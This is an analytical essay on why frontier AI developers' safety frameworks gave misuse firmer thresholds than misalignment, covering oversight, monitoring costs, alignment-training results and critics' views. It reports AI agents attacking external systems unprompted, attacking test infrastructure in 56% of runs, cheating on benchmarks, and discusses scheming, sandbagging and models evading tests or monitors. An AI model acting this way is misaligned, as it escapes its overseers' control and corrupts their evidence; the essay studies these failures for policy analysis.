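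"Instruction alignment" requires only that the model reliably follow instructions, including vague ones, and that those instructions rule out the routes to severe harm. OpenAI would support this with training and with its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Large-scale use or realistic tests would have to show that the model consistently does what users want, and an attempt to escape a container or a lie to please the user would count against the claim. A developer therefore has to establish both that the model obeys and that its instructions have no dangerous gaps. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and an instruction not to would have helped only if someone had thought of it and the agents had obeyed.

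"Reliable and robust system oversight" does not require the model to have good aims. Another AI system monitors the agent's actions, people approve some of them, and the developer keeps records that the agent can't edit. OpenAI proposes testing this oversight by having people train a hostile agent or act as one, and measuring what share of the harmful behaviour the monitors detect. OpenAI would also have to show that people understand the warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs, or that the system blocks the harmful action.

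The final claim, "system architecture", is that the model lacks the access it would need to do harm. The developer can restrict its access to the internet, passwords and files, and its ability to keep running. The evidence would come from testers' attacks on those restrictions and from "canary evaluations", in which the model faces weaker versions of the real controls. A model that can't get past the weaker versions probably can't get past the real ones, although this inference assumes that the model was trying.

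Oversight and architecture are the closest equivalents to the misuse safeguards, because testers can play the adversary. But they make agents less useful. An agent without internet access or passwords is safer but can't do much of the work customers want, and a customer who has to approve each step is doing part of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

OpenAI's framework rarely requires safeguards against misalignment, because only a High rating in cybersecurity clearly triggers them, and then only for large-scale use inside OpenAI. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods might bypass the company's controls and leave it unable to track and limit any other risk. A model that greatly speeds up AI research would presumably also have considerable access inside the company, yet a High rating for self-improvement brings only security controls.

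### How much assurance was enough

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, reviewed the new version soon after OpenAI published it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use, which he thought much better than the single sentence on alignment in the 2023 version. But he found the proposed safeguards inadequate and objected that OpenAI did not say how much assurance it needed.

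OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. As Stein-Perlman points out, this sounds like the right standard for any dangerous ability at any level, so readers learn almost nothing from it about what OpenAI would accept. The five claims make the problem worse because one can be enough. OpenAI could in principle rely on value alignment alone for a given route to harm, with tests and past behaviour as evidence.

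Stein-Perlman argues that tests of behaviour can't provide strong evidence against scheming, since a model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurs during testing. He was very concerned about OpenAI's use of value alignment and instruction alignment. He thought oversight and architecture could be good but expected OpenAI's assessments of them to have serious flaws. That expectation partly reflects his view that the company was very untrustworthy on safety, but his argument about rare behaviour does not depend on that view.

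In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework requires the company to choose a way of measuring each safeguard's effectiveness, set a level that the safeguard must reach, and describe the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group. So OpenAI did plan to set standards, but its own staff would set them separately for each deployment. This supports Stein-Perlman's complaint that the published document was not much of a commitment, though it doesn't show that the company would apply no standard.

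Stein-Perlman found it equally unclear what level of assurance against misuse would be enough, but he worried less about misuse because small-scale cases would probably come to light before large-scale ones, and a developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it. That reasoning depends on early failures being small and visible. A scheming model would have reason to avoid such failures, and the developer might already have given it access to important systems by the time the first failure appeared.

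Google DeepMind's rule allows it to accept a stealthy model if dangerous propensities are very unlikely. Applying this rule raises the same difficulty, because someone has to specify what evidence would show this.

### What alignment training had achieved

Developers could also try to remove the misbehaviour itself, and by 2026 they had encouraging results. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on training intended to stop models from scheming. The training reduced covert actions but also made the models more aware of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, and researchers can't tell how much from the tests alone.

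Anthropic's main result came in August 2026 and concerned a more limited question. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Not all ten are misalignment in the sense of a model pursuing the wrong aims. Giving in to jailbreaks, for example, belongs with misuse.

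For each problem, four agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first surveyed the published research. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score on three to five public benchmarks, and tried again. A separate monitor read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

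The best methods improved the scores on all ten problems. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger and on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, where the trained models outscored the untrained one on every problem. The trained models also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI model stages a conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour and grades the response. Using diverse tests mattered, because optimising for a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over to others.

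Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the humans attempted, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap, against an average of 20% for six human proposals. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because their best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic therefore treats the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

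Few of the drawbacks of a pause apply here. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. However, the trained models followed instructions less accurately in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These drops were within the margin of error, but the test was too small to reliably detect drops below about 11 to 13 points. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running the same method to get a lucky score, though none of those attempts became a reported result.

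In the trial closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in only about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten problems together. The released Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, closed 72%, so a model Anthropic was already selling remained well short of a perfect score on the company's own audit.

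The larger limitation is that the agents could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks could measure success, and they acknowledge that the method does not help with failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models undergo. Their work is good evidence that developers can reduce familiar bad behaviour cheaply, but much weaker evidence about models that hide their aims, where developers most need reassurance.

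OpenAI has comparable results for Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that the agents had been running. It measured whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test, where an automatic reviewer had just refused an action, Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

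The rate of the behaviour that caused the incident fell from 56% to zero, which is substantial progress. But the test repeated a failure that OpenAI already knew about and had focused on in training. OpenAI also acknowledges in Astra's system card that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what such results show about their behaviour elsewhere.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI therefore added monitoring, which it described in August 2026. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. These look at the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. When the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another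 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, meaning running a model as opposed to updating it. The figure varied a lot between kinds of training and testing. For the public release of Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools and said this required significant computing power.

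The invented developer from the earlier example spent $500,000 a day on compute and would have lost $100,000 a day by withholding its new model. Monitoring everything at OpenAI's rate of 20% of compute spending would also cost $100,000 a day, so the developer would gain nothing by releasing the model. If only a quarter of its compute went to agents using tools, monitoring just those agents would cost $25,000 a day, which is affordable but between four and five times the $5,500 total for the 2026 misuse classifiers. The 20% figure comes from OpenAI's internal work, so monitoring a public product could cost much more or less.

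Compute requirements alone don't distinguish misuse safeguards from misalignment safeguards. Anthropic's first practical misuse classifiers needed 23.7% more compute, and a year later the company had cut this to about 1%. The compute needed to monitor for misalignment might fall similarly. But a large part of Anthropic's saving came from handling most traffic with a check of internal activity that uses very little compute, and OpenAI's 20% already includes a similar first stage. Further savings may be harder to find, particularly since the investigators have to read long records of an agent's work.

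The monitor also causes problems for customers. If it stops a task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing. For companies that have built the model into their own software, the task stops without that option. Refusing a chemistry question annoys the user, but stopping an agent several hours into a job may waste a good deal of the customer's money.

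The system's effectiveness also depends on the model. Astra behaved better in tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that its monitorability (how easily a monitor can detect its misbehaviour) was lower. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about catching most of the cheating in its study because Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warned that future models might not. Misuse classifiers have less of this weakness, if any, because a dangerous recipe has to be legible to the criminal who wants to use it.

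### Whether pausing was the only alternative

Developers could limit an agent's access, record its actions and require a person to approve the risky ones, all while keeping the model in use. The claim that they could do nothing about misalignment short of pausing is therefore false if taken literally. OpenAI listed all three measures in April 2025, the month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its biological classifiers. A developer that wanted to write duties about misalignment into its framework could have required these measures.

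Misuse also had no agreed standard for when safeguards were enough. Anthropic decided for itself what "robust to persistent attempts" meant, but it could describe its protection in terms that outsiders could examine and partly test, such as how many hours a skilled attacker needed to find a universal jailbreak. Developers could have done something similar for oversight by publishing how often monitors caught people playing a hostile agent. Value alignment had no comparable measure, and existing tests were least informative about the models that would be most dangerous.

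Without a standard, a pause becomes more likely even when partial safeguards exist. OpenAI promised a halt at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and this rule applied equally to biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. A developer that expected to specify such safeguards for biology could accept the rule with some confidence. If it had written the same rule for misalignment, it would have risked stopping with no clear way to show that it was safe to resume.

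By late 2026, OpenAI was combining the partial remedies. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, assigns them to stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI had already said that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. That summer, it had paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten isolation, widen monitoring and raise its requirements for evidence of alignment, then resumed under a standard it had set itself.

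## The argument that developers chose the risks they could fix, and its defence

Anthropic and OpenAI could release models that might have passed a misuse threshold because they had ways to screen what those models told people. Against misalignment they had partial measures and no settled way of showing that these were enough. The remedy explanation holds that this difference also shaped what developers wrote in their frameworks. In steps, the argument is:

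1. Developers had safeguards against misuse that let them keep a capable model on release at a tolerable cost.
2. They had no comparable safeguards against misalignment.
3. A binding capability threshold obliges a developer to have adequate safeguards when a model reaches it, or else to hold the model back.
4. A binding threshold for misalignment would therefore have been more likely to force a pause than one for misuse.
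5. A developer that finds a risk costly to fix will give that risk a lesser place in its framework.
6. Developers therefore gave misalignment a lesser place than misuse, at least partly because they lacked a remedy for it.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good for 2025, and the third describes rules that OpenAI and others had published. The weakest step is the fifth, that a developer will give a risk a less prominent place in its framework if the risk is costly to fix. Cost is a reason to avoid a commitment, but a developer can avoid the cost in other ways, such as including the risk and setting the threshold so high that no model will reach it for years.

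OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement may be an example. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by speeding up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. In his newsletter review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz calculated that OpenAI could go through at least three generations of models before it knew it had sustained that pace, although he accepts that the speed measure is only a backstop. Setting a very high threshold might count as giving a risk lower priority. But if it does, almost any treatment of misalignment would fit the remedy explanation, which would make the explanation hard to disprove.

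The dates are another difficulty for this argument. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks in 2023. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he wrote that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably was still an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution within any particular time. Yet by then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all put biological weapons or catastrophic misuse in their frameworks. The argument can therefore explain these early frameworks only if developers expected to find a deployable mitigation for misuse but not for misalignment. The closest thing to a record of that expectation is OpenAI's remark, in its 2023 beta framework, that grouping risks by domain gave it more options for tailored mitigations.

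### What OpenAI wrote about its categories

OpenAI came close to linking its risk categories to its safeguards when it announced version 2 of its framework in April 2025. It described Tracked Categories as "established areas where we have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". It expected some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from science, engineering and research, including from the abilities it was tracking. It wrote that investing early in measurement and safeguards would let it "safely unlock the benefits".

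OpenAI's wording could hardly fit the remedy explanation better, but OpenAI was describing the categories and did not say that it had chosen them because safeguards existed. A hospital might describe its burns unit as the ward with specialist staff and equipment. That wouldn't reveal whether the hospital opened the unit because it already had the staff or hired them to run it.

OpenAI mentioned evaluations alongside safeguards, so the sentence supports the measurement explanation at least as well as the safeguards one. The safeguards explanation also fits self-improvement, one of the three categories, badly. At the High level, self-improvement required only security controls, which do little about how a model behaves inside the company. If each category had needed a deployable mitigation, self-improvement would probably not have qualified.

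OpenAI gave its reasons for leaving other risks in the Research Categories, and the lack of a remedy isn't among them. It wrote that some of these areas needed more research and threat modelling before it could measure them rigorously, and that others did not cause harm directly but could undermine the safeguards it relied on elsewhere. A company avoiding an awkward commitment would probably not say so, but these reasons are consistent with OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk, which also leave out safeguards.

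The change log for version 2 is a second piece of evidence. In it, OpenAI noted that it can usually make a model safer without making it less capable. Under the beta, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after mitigation was medium or lower, but it had not explained how it would bring a high-risk model down to that level. Mowshowitz had hoped that writing a plan would make OpenAI realise that its existing mitigations were inadequate and that it might have to remove the dangerous ability. Version 2 made clear that OpenAI would normally keep the ability and add safeguards.

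This matters commercially, since biologists pay partly for help troubleshooting laboratory procedures. By 2025, OpenAI evidently did not expect to lose the product if a model reached a threshold. But the change log concerns what OpenAI does once a model has reached a threshold in any category, so it can't be used to explain why some risks had thresholds and others did not.

OpenAI's instructions to its Safety Advisory Group reflect the same preference for remedies that leave the business running. The group is to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023 for grouping risks by domain. The two statements give some support to the remedy explanation, although most companies would write the same about any safety rule.

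### What the critics objected to

Most parts of the argument come from critics of the frameworks. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks, including OpenAI's beta, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the review as the three writers' own view. They believe superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but argue that the frameworks look weak even to someone who is less worried.

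Collman and colleagues compare developing advanced AI to crossing a minefield, in which developers are best at avoiding the mines they can already detect and make little allowance for the rest. They think a sound framework would estimate both the chance that the developer will fail to find an adequate mitigation and the risk that remains after it has applied every mitigation it has. None of the five frameworks did this. Collman and colleagues suspect the reason is partly commercial, because an honest estimate would discourage investors and lead policymakers to question whether to let the companies continue.

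Collman and colleagues also object that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework treated AI that speeds up AI research as a misuse risk, in which other people use the model to build powerful systems. They think the main danger is that the leading developers will themselves build a system that nobody can control, and that protections against customers or thieves would not help with that. Google DeepMind had in effect described a hard risk as one for which it had safeguards. Collman and colleagues attribute this to a mistaken assumption that a model is under control as long as only the company uses it. If they are right, the classification was an error and not a tactic.

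Collman and colleagues' main complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers chose the risks they could fix. They accuse developers of assuming that they can "conjure working safeguards" for complex agents within months or years. Developers that confident would have had little reason to leave misalignment out of their frameworks, because they would expect to deal with it too. Both accounts can be true only if developers privately doubted their safeguards. Collman and colleagues don't claim to know whether developers did, and write that they can only guess at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism behind the gaps.

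Stein-Perlman had already found OpenAI's proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he argued that preventing misuse through an API is much easier than preventing harm from misalignment or stopping states from stealing a model, and that "we largely know how to do it". An API lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers.

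He thought the companies were much further behind on the larger problems. Anthropic promised that once its AI could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write a case showing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels, but it said little about how. xAI planned to measure lying and sycophancy and make the model more honest if necessary, but this plan would miss a model that schemes subtly.

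Theft of models by states is a useful test of the remedy explanation, because classifiers can't block this route to misuse. Protection against states is also very expensive, and here too Stein-Perlman found weak commitments. Only Anthropic said it aimed to withstand states, and he didn't think it was on track. OpenAI had not yet written a standard beyond its existing security. Developers thus made fairly firm commitments on misuse that classifiers could stop but vague ones on theft by states, as the remedy explanation predicts. Difficulty of measurement explains this less well, since developers were already testing the abilities that make a stolen model dangerous.

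Mowshowitz objected to version 2 on different grounds. He wrote that OpenAI's framework "only applies to specific named and measurable things that might go wrong", so OpenAI has no rule against a route to harm that it can't describe. He thinks this approach can work for models whose behaviour people can anticipate but will fail against one more intelligent than its developers. His sharpest criticism was about models that try to undermine their safeguards. OpenAI proposed to respond by making sure the safeguards could withstand such a model. Mowshowitz thinks a company that finds this behaviour in a highly capable model should not consider releasing it at all.

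His remark about incentives came closest to the remedy explanation. He wrote that every precaution in version 2 made good business sense, and that he saw no sign of OpenAI doing anything bad for business because it was the responsible thing to do. This goes a little too far, since the halt that OpenAI promised at the Critical level would be very bad for business, though no model was at that level then.

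None of these critics makes the whole argument, and none tries to prove that a developer gave a risk lower priority because the remedy was costly. The numbered steps combine a commercial motive from Collman and colleagues, Stein-Perlman's comparison of difficulty, and Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's plan.

### Whether cost changed the rules

Some evidence, nearly all of it about Anthropic, suggests that cost has this effect. In its first framework, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Collman and colleagues found that it had removed this promise from the revised version. Anthropic also narrowed its security standard to exclude insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's parameters. Stein-Perlman says it did this just before it would have had to meet the standard, and presumes that it could not have met the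 old one.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to stop training a model that had reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. One of Anthropic's reasons bears on the weakest step. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review of the new Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic's name for its framework), explains that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very burdensome mitigations or even pause.

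So a developer has acknowledged that how burdensome a remedy is can affect how it applies its own framework. Anthropic was justifying looser rules at the time, so it had a motive to say that the old ones had backfired. But the account is plausible, and it fits the release of Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic had its classifiers ready and was willing to assume that the model might have passed the threshold.

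In all these cases, though, Anthropic was loosening a commitment it had already made. A developer deciding which risks to list faces a similar temptation and can give in to it more easily, because outsiders can't spot an omission the way they can spot a deleted promise. That makes the remedy explanation more believable and also explains why the evidence for it is thin.

### Why a commitment needs a "then"

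A defender of the frameworks can accept that developers preferred risks with remedies and argue that this was sensible. Developers have built their frameworks largely from what Karnofsky calls if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as a key part of them. Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain mitigations in place, and it will delay release or development if necessary. A developer that can't say what it would do if its model turned out to deceive it hasn't committed itself to anything. On this view, OpenAI was being honest when it put the less understood dangers under study, because a rule with no workable response would have given false comfort.

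Karnofsky's account does not fully support this defence. His worked example is a model that could guide a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. If the developer can't meet these conditions, it should not deploy the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development once there are warning signs. The "then" in an if-then commitment can therefore be a pause, so a developer can make the commitment without a working classifier.

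Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, set out conditions for choosing "tripwires", his term for the abilities at which such a commitment takes effect. The ability should pose a plausible threat that could do very high damage, such as a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. It should also be described specifically enough to guide the design of demanding tests, and be one that might emerge fairly soon.

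Karnofsky's remaining condition is nearly the reverse of what the defence requires. He wants tripwires for risks that could be challenging to mitigate. If quick and cheap measures would remove a risk, he reasons, developers should adopt them as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible, and there is no clear need for a commitment.

Karnofsky gave three examples of mitigations that are difficult enough. Two are for preventing misuse: getting a model to refuse reliably and protecting its parameters from theft. The third is "assurance against rogue AI", a strong plan for avoiding, detecting or countering a misaligned model that seeks power. He acknowledged that the science was young and that it wasn't clear how or when anyone could do this reliably, but he still listed it as a good fit. His conditions therefore don't require a mitigation to be feasible, and by his standards the lack of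 an easy remedy for misalignment was a reason to include it.

He does say in the Carnegie Endowment primer that if-then commitments suit areas where prevention is feasible. But he is contrasting prevention with response, and the risks he considers a poor fit are mainly those that build up through many smaller incidents. That might exclude a model that quietly biases research for months, but it would not exclude one that escapes its developer's control in a single event.

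His condition about damage gives the defence more support, because it contains a cost test. In principle, the mitigations should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, or $1 billion in expected damage. A classifier that removed the risk for $10 million would pass the test, but a pause that cost $5 billion would fail, although the danger is the same. A developer could apply this test in good faith and end up with thresholds only for the risks it could fix cheaply.

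The result changes if the catastrophe is larger. With a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $100 billion, and even the pause is worthwhile. People who put misalignment first tend to consider losses of at least that size, so the disagreement depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Karnofsky calls the risks from rogue AI "speculative and highly debatable", while noting that some people invoke extinction. This uncertainty gives a developer a lot of room to choose a probability that supports the answer it finds convenient.

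Karnofsky's own tripwires, like the developers' categories, are mostly about misuse. Five of the six concern chemical and biological weapons, hacking and persuasion. Misalignment comes in mainly through the sixth, the ability to automate AI research, and he mentions evasion of oversight only as a possible addition. This counts somewhat against the remedy explanation, because he did not require a feasible remedy and still focused on misuse. But he was not independent of the companies. He drew his threat models partly from conversations with their staff, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

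### Fixing first what can be fixed

A more modest defence is that developers had to start somewhere. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should manage risk the way they make products, by releasing an early version and improving it. Mature risk management might take decades, and he thought the realistic alternative to a rough commitment was to delay managing the risk. He suggested critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

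For the choice of risks, this means starting with a danger like biological weapons, where a developer can build a safeguard and test it, and extending the framework to harder dangers later. This order makes sense because a classifier that stops a novice from making a pathogen prevents harm whether or not the developer has made any progress on deception. Some of the work also helps with the harder dangers. Karnofsky notes in his primer that many threats call for the same mitigations, such as strong security for a model's parameters.

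But the history of the misuse safeguards counts against waiting until a remedy exists. Anthropic made its commitment first, and several of its teams, including security and red teaming, then "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time, according to a company statement that Karnofsky quotes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the first goal of such policies was to create "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on mitigations. If a threshold helps to produce a safeguard, a developer that waits for the safeguard before setting the threshold loses one of the threshold's main benefits.

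Some of the match between risk categories and remedies may exist because developers worked hardest on remedies for the categories they had already chosen. The frameworks may therefore be partly responsible for the gap in 2025 between good misuse classifiers and doubtful alignment tests. Misalignment would probably have been the harder problem anyway, but nobody knows how much smaller the gap would have been if companies had faced a deadline for addressing it.

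Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3 of Anthropic's policy, now considers the strategy of specific commitments an error and favours aspirational goals, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A threshold probably works best where the developer can see a way to meet it without too great a sacrifice. Where it can't, the company may abandon the threshold before it develops the safeguard.

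### Whether misalignment could have had a threshold

Under most versions of this defence, the available remedies did influence which risks developers chose. Defenders who argue that a commitment needs a workable response, or that developers were right to start with what they could fix, dispute only that this was wrong. Defenders who use the cost test accept the influence too. Anyone who wants to deny it altogether needs a different reason, such as that developers could not measure misalignment well enough to set a threshold. OpenAI gave roughly this reason for leaving long-range autonomy and self-replication out of its Tracked Categories.

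The defence is much weaker as a reason for setting no threshold for the harder risk. OpenAI had already written thresholds without having the remedies, and its promise to halt at the Critical level was a rule for that situation. It could have written the same rule for a model that can replicate itself or act on its own for long periods.

OpenAI had drafted responses for models that deliberately underperform in tests or undermine their safeguards, but it had not defined a level of deception or sabotage that would make those responses compulsory. Mowshowitz proposed that OpenAI use judgment to decide. He wanted it to define High and Critical levels for these risks even where it had no test for them, and to treat a model as High if it suspected the model might be. For self-replication, he suggested keeping the 2023 definition of Critical until OpenAI had a better one.

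Google DeepMind showed in February 2025 that a developer could set a threshold at the point where its safeguard became inadequate. Version 2.0 of its framework had two levels for a model's ability to reason about undermining human control. At the lower level, the company would rely on automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. The higher level marked the point at which that monitoring would no longer be enough. Collman and colleagues doubted that the company would know when a model had reached that point. That is a fair objection to the test, but staff and outsiders can still learn from a poorly tested threshold what the company is supposed to be watching for.

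Others had also proposed responses to the harder risks. For systems that could escape human control, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called on governments to be ready to halt development and deployment until adequate protections existed. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommended four minimum safeguards for AI that does AI research, but noted that nobody had clear criteria for meaningful human approval.

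The best reason for caution is that a loosely worded threshold can trigger too soon. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule written in 2020 under which developers would pause if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that companies should now pause, because models have since done this and nobody knows the right mitigations. A developer would more likely take this as a warning against loose wording, because the imagined rule does not distinguish a model that lies in an artificial test from one that could take over its developer's computers. A company that expects to break one of its rules may also take the others less seriously, and Anthropic's retreat from its pledge makes this a practical concern.

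A developer could have answered much of this objection by making an investigation its first response. Karnofsky proposed this for persuasion, where he could not say in advance what the right mitigation would be. If a model crossed his tripwire, the developer could begin a more intensive review of its persuasive abilities and their likely effects. Requiring the same kind of review for long-range autonomy or sabotage would have taken some of OpenAI's staff time in 2025, and would have led to a pause only if the review had found something serious.

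## What could be measured and what governments asked for

Developers may have put misuse first for reasons other than the available safeguards. They may have written binding rules only for dangers they knew how to test for, or concentrated on the dangers that worried governments. OpenAI has published an unusually explicit account of how it chooses which dangers to cover, and that account supports the testing explanation.

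### OpenAI's five criteria

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths.
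- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without advanced AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed this list. Meta had published four criteria in February 2025, in nearly the same words. OpenAI made "measurable" a separate criterion, whereas Meta required a plausible risk to include at least one "simulatable" scenario. Meta wanted to focus on urgent dangers rather than spread its effort across "theoretical risks" that its technology might never present. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, similarly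 justifies special treatment for risks with a credible pathway to extreme harm and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible.

None of these criteria depends on whether the developer has a safeguard. "Irremediable" refers to whether people can repair the harm afterwards, for example by restoring a hospital's computers from backups, while a classifier works before the harm occurs. A harm that classifiers almost always prevent could still be irremediable when it does occur, and so could a harm that nobody knows how to prevent.

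Misalignment should meet that standard. A model that has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control may be impossible to recall, and Meta now defines loss of control as a situation that people cannot feasibly reverse. Misalignment should also count as net new, because the tools of 2021 could not plan and carry out a catastrophe on their own. The likely obstacles are therefore "plausible" and "measurable", which is consistent with OpenAI's reason for not tracking long-range autonomy and self-replication. "Measurable" is especially hard to satisfy because it is worded in terms of capability tests, while two of OpenAI's Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, also depend on a model's propensities.

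The criteria can't fully explain the original choice, though. OpenAI published them in April 2025, sixteen months after it had put biology and cybersecurity in its beta framework. They may describe reasoning its staff already used, or a later justification for a list OpenAI already had.

### Testing for a weapon and testing for hidden aims

A developer can test whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen. Biologists can divide the work into stages, write questions about each, and say which answers are right. The developer can then run an uplift trial, in which one group of novices uses the internet and another uses the internet and the model. If, for example, the first group completed 30% of the steps correctly and the second 55%, the model's estimated uplift would be 25 percentage points. According to METR, Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials for novices, a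 test of how well the model could automate the acquisition of a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions.

A developer may also want to know whether the model has hidden aims. No profession has experience with long deceptions by models, so nobody can list the stages with the same confidence. There is no obvious control group either, and a dishonest model that recognises the test can pass it.

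Sandbagging can also spoil a biology test, but OpenAI can then assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability and choose safeguards to match. The equivalent for hidden aims is to assume that the model is hostile. A developer can build oversight on that assumption, but the assumption applies to every model, so it can't serve as a threshold that only some models reach.

The best argument for the measurement explanation is that a capability threshold is useful only if staff can tell when a model has reached it. The European Union adopted the same principle in its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. One measure, quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company that tried to write such a tier for a model's hidden aims might never find grounds to apply it, or might have to apply it to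 every model.

But tests for misuse were less conclusive than this comparison suggests. Meta conceded in its first framework that evaluations could not yet give definitive figures for uplift, so senior staff would make the final judgment. It set thresholds for biology anyway, and Anthropic and OpenAI later acted on theirs without definitive evidence that a model had crossed them.

The early history fits the measurement explanation less well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, which compares Anthropic's first framework with OpenAI's beta, calls the risks of autonomy and loss of control "more speculative" than those of weapons and hacking. Yet it describes Anthropic's procedures for testing autonomy as "impressively detailed", with clearly defined tasks, and those for testing misuse as much less well defined. This may be because METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped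 Anthropic write the framework and had already tested both Claude and GPT-4. If the quality of the tests had determined which risks got the firmest rules, autonomy would have had them in 2023.

Those autonomy tests showed whether a model was able to act alone, not whether it would, but the biology tests also measure only ability. Developers supply the intention by assuming that a criminal is using the model, and they could have assumed a hostile model in the same way. A defender of putting misuse first could still reasonably reply that developers also needed a convincing account of how autonomy leads to catastrophe.

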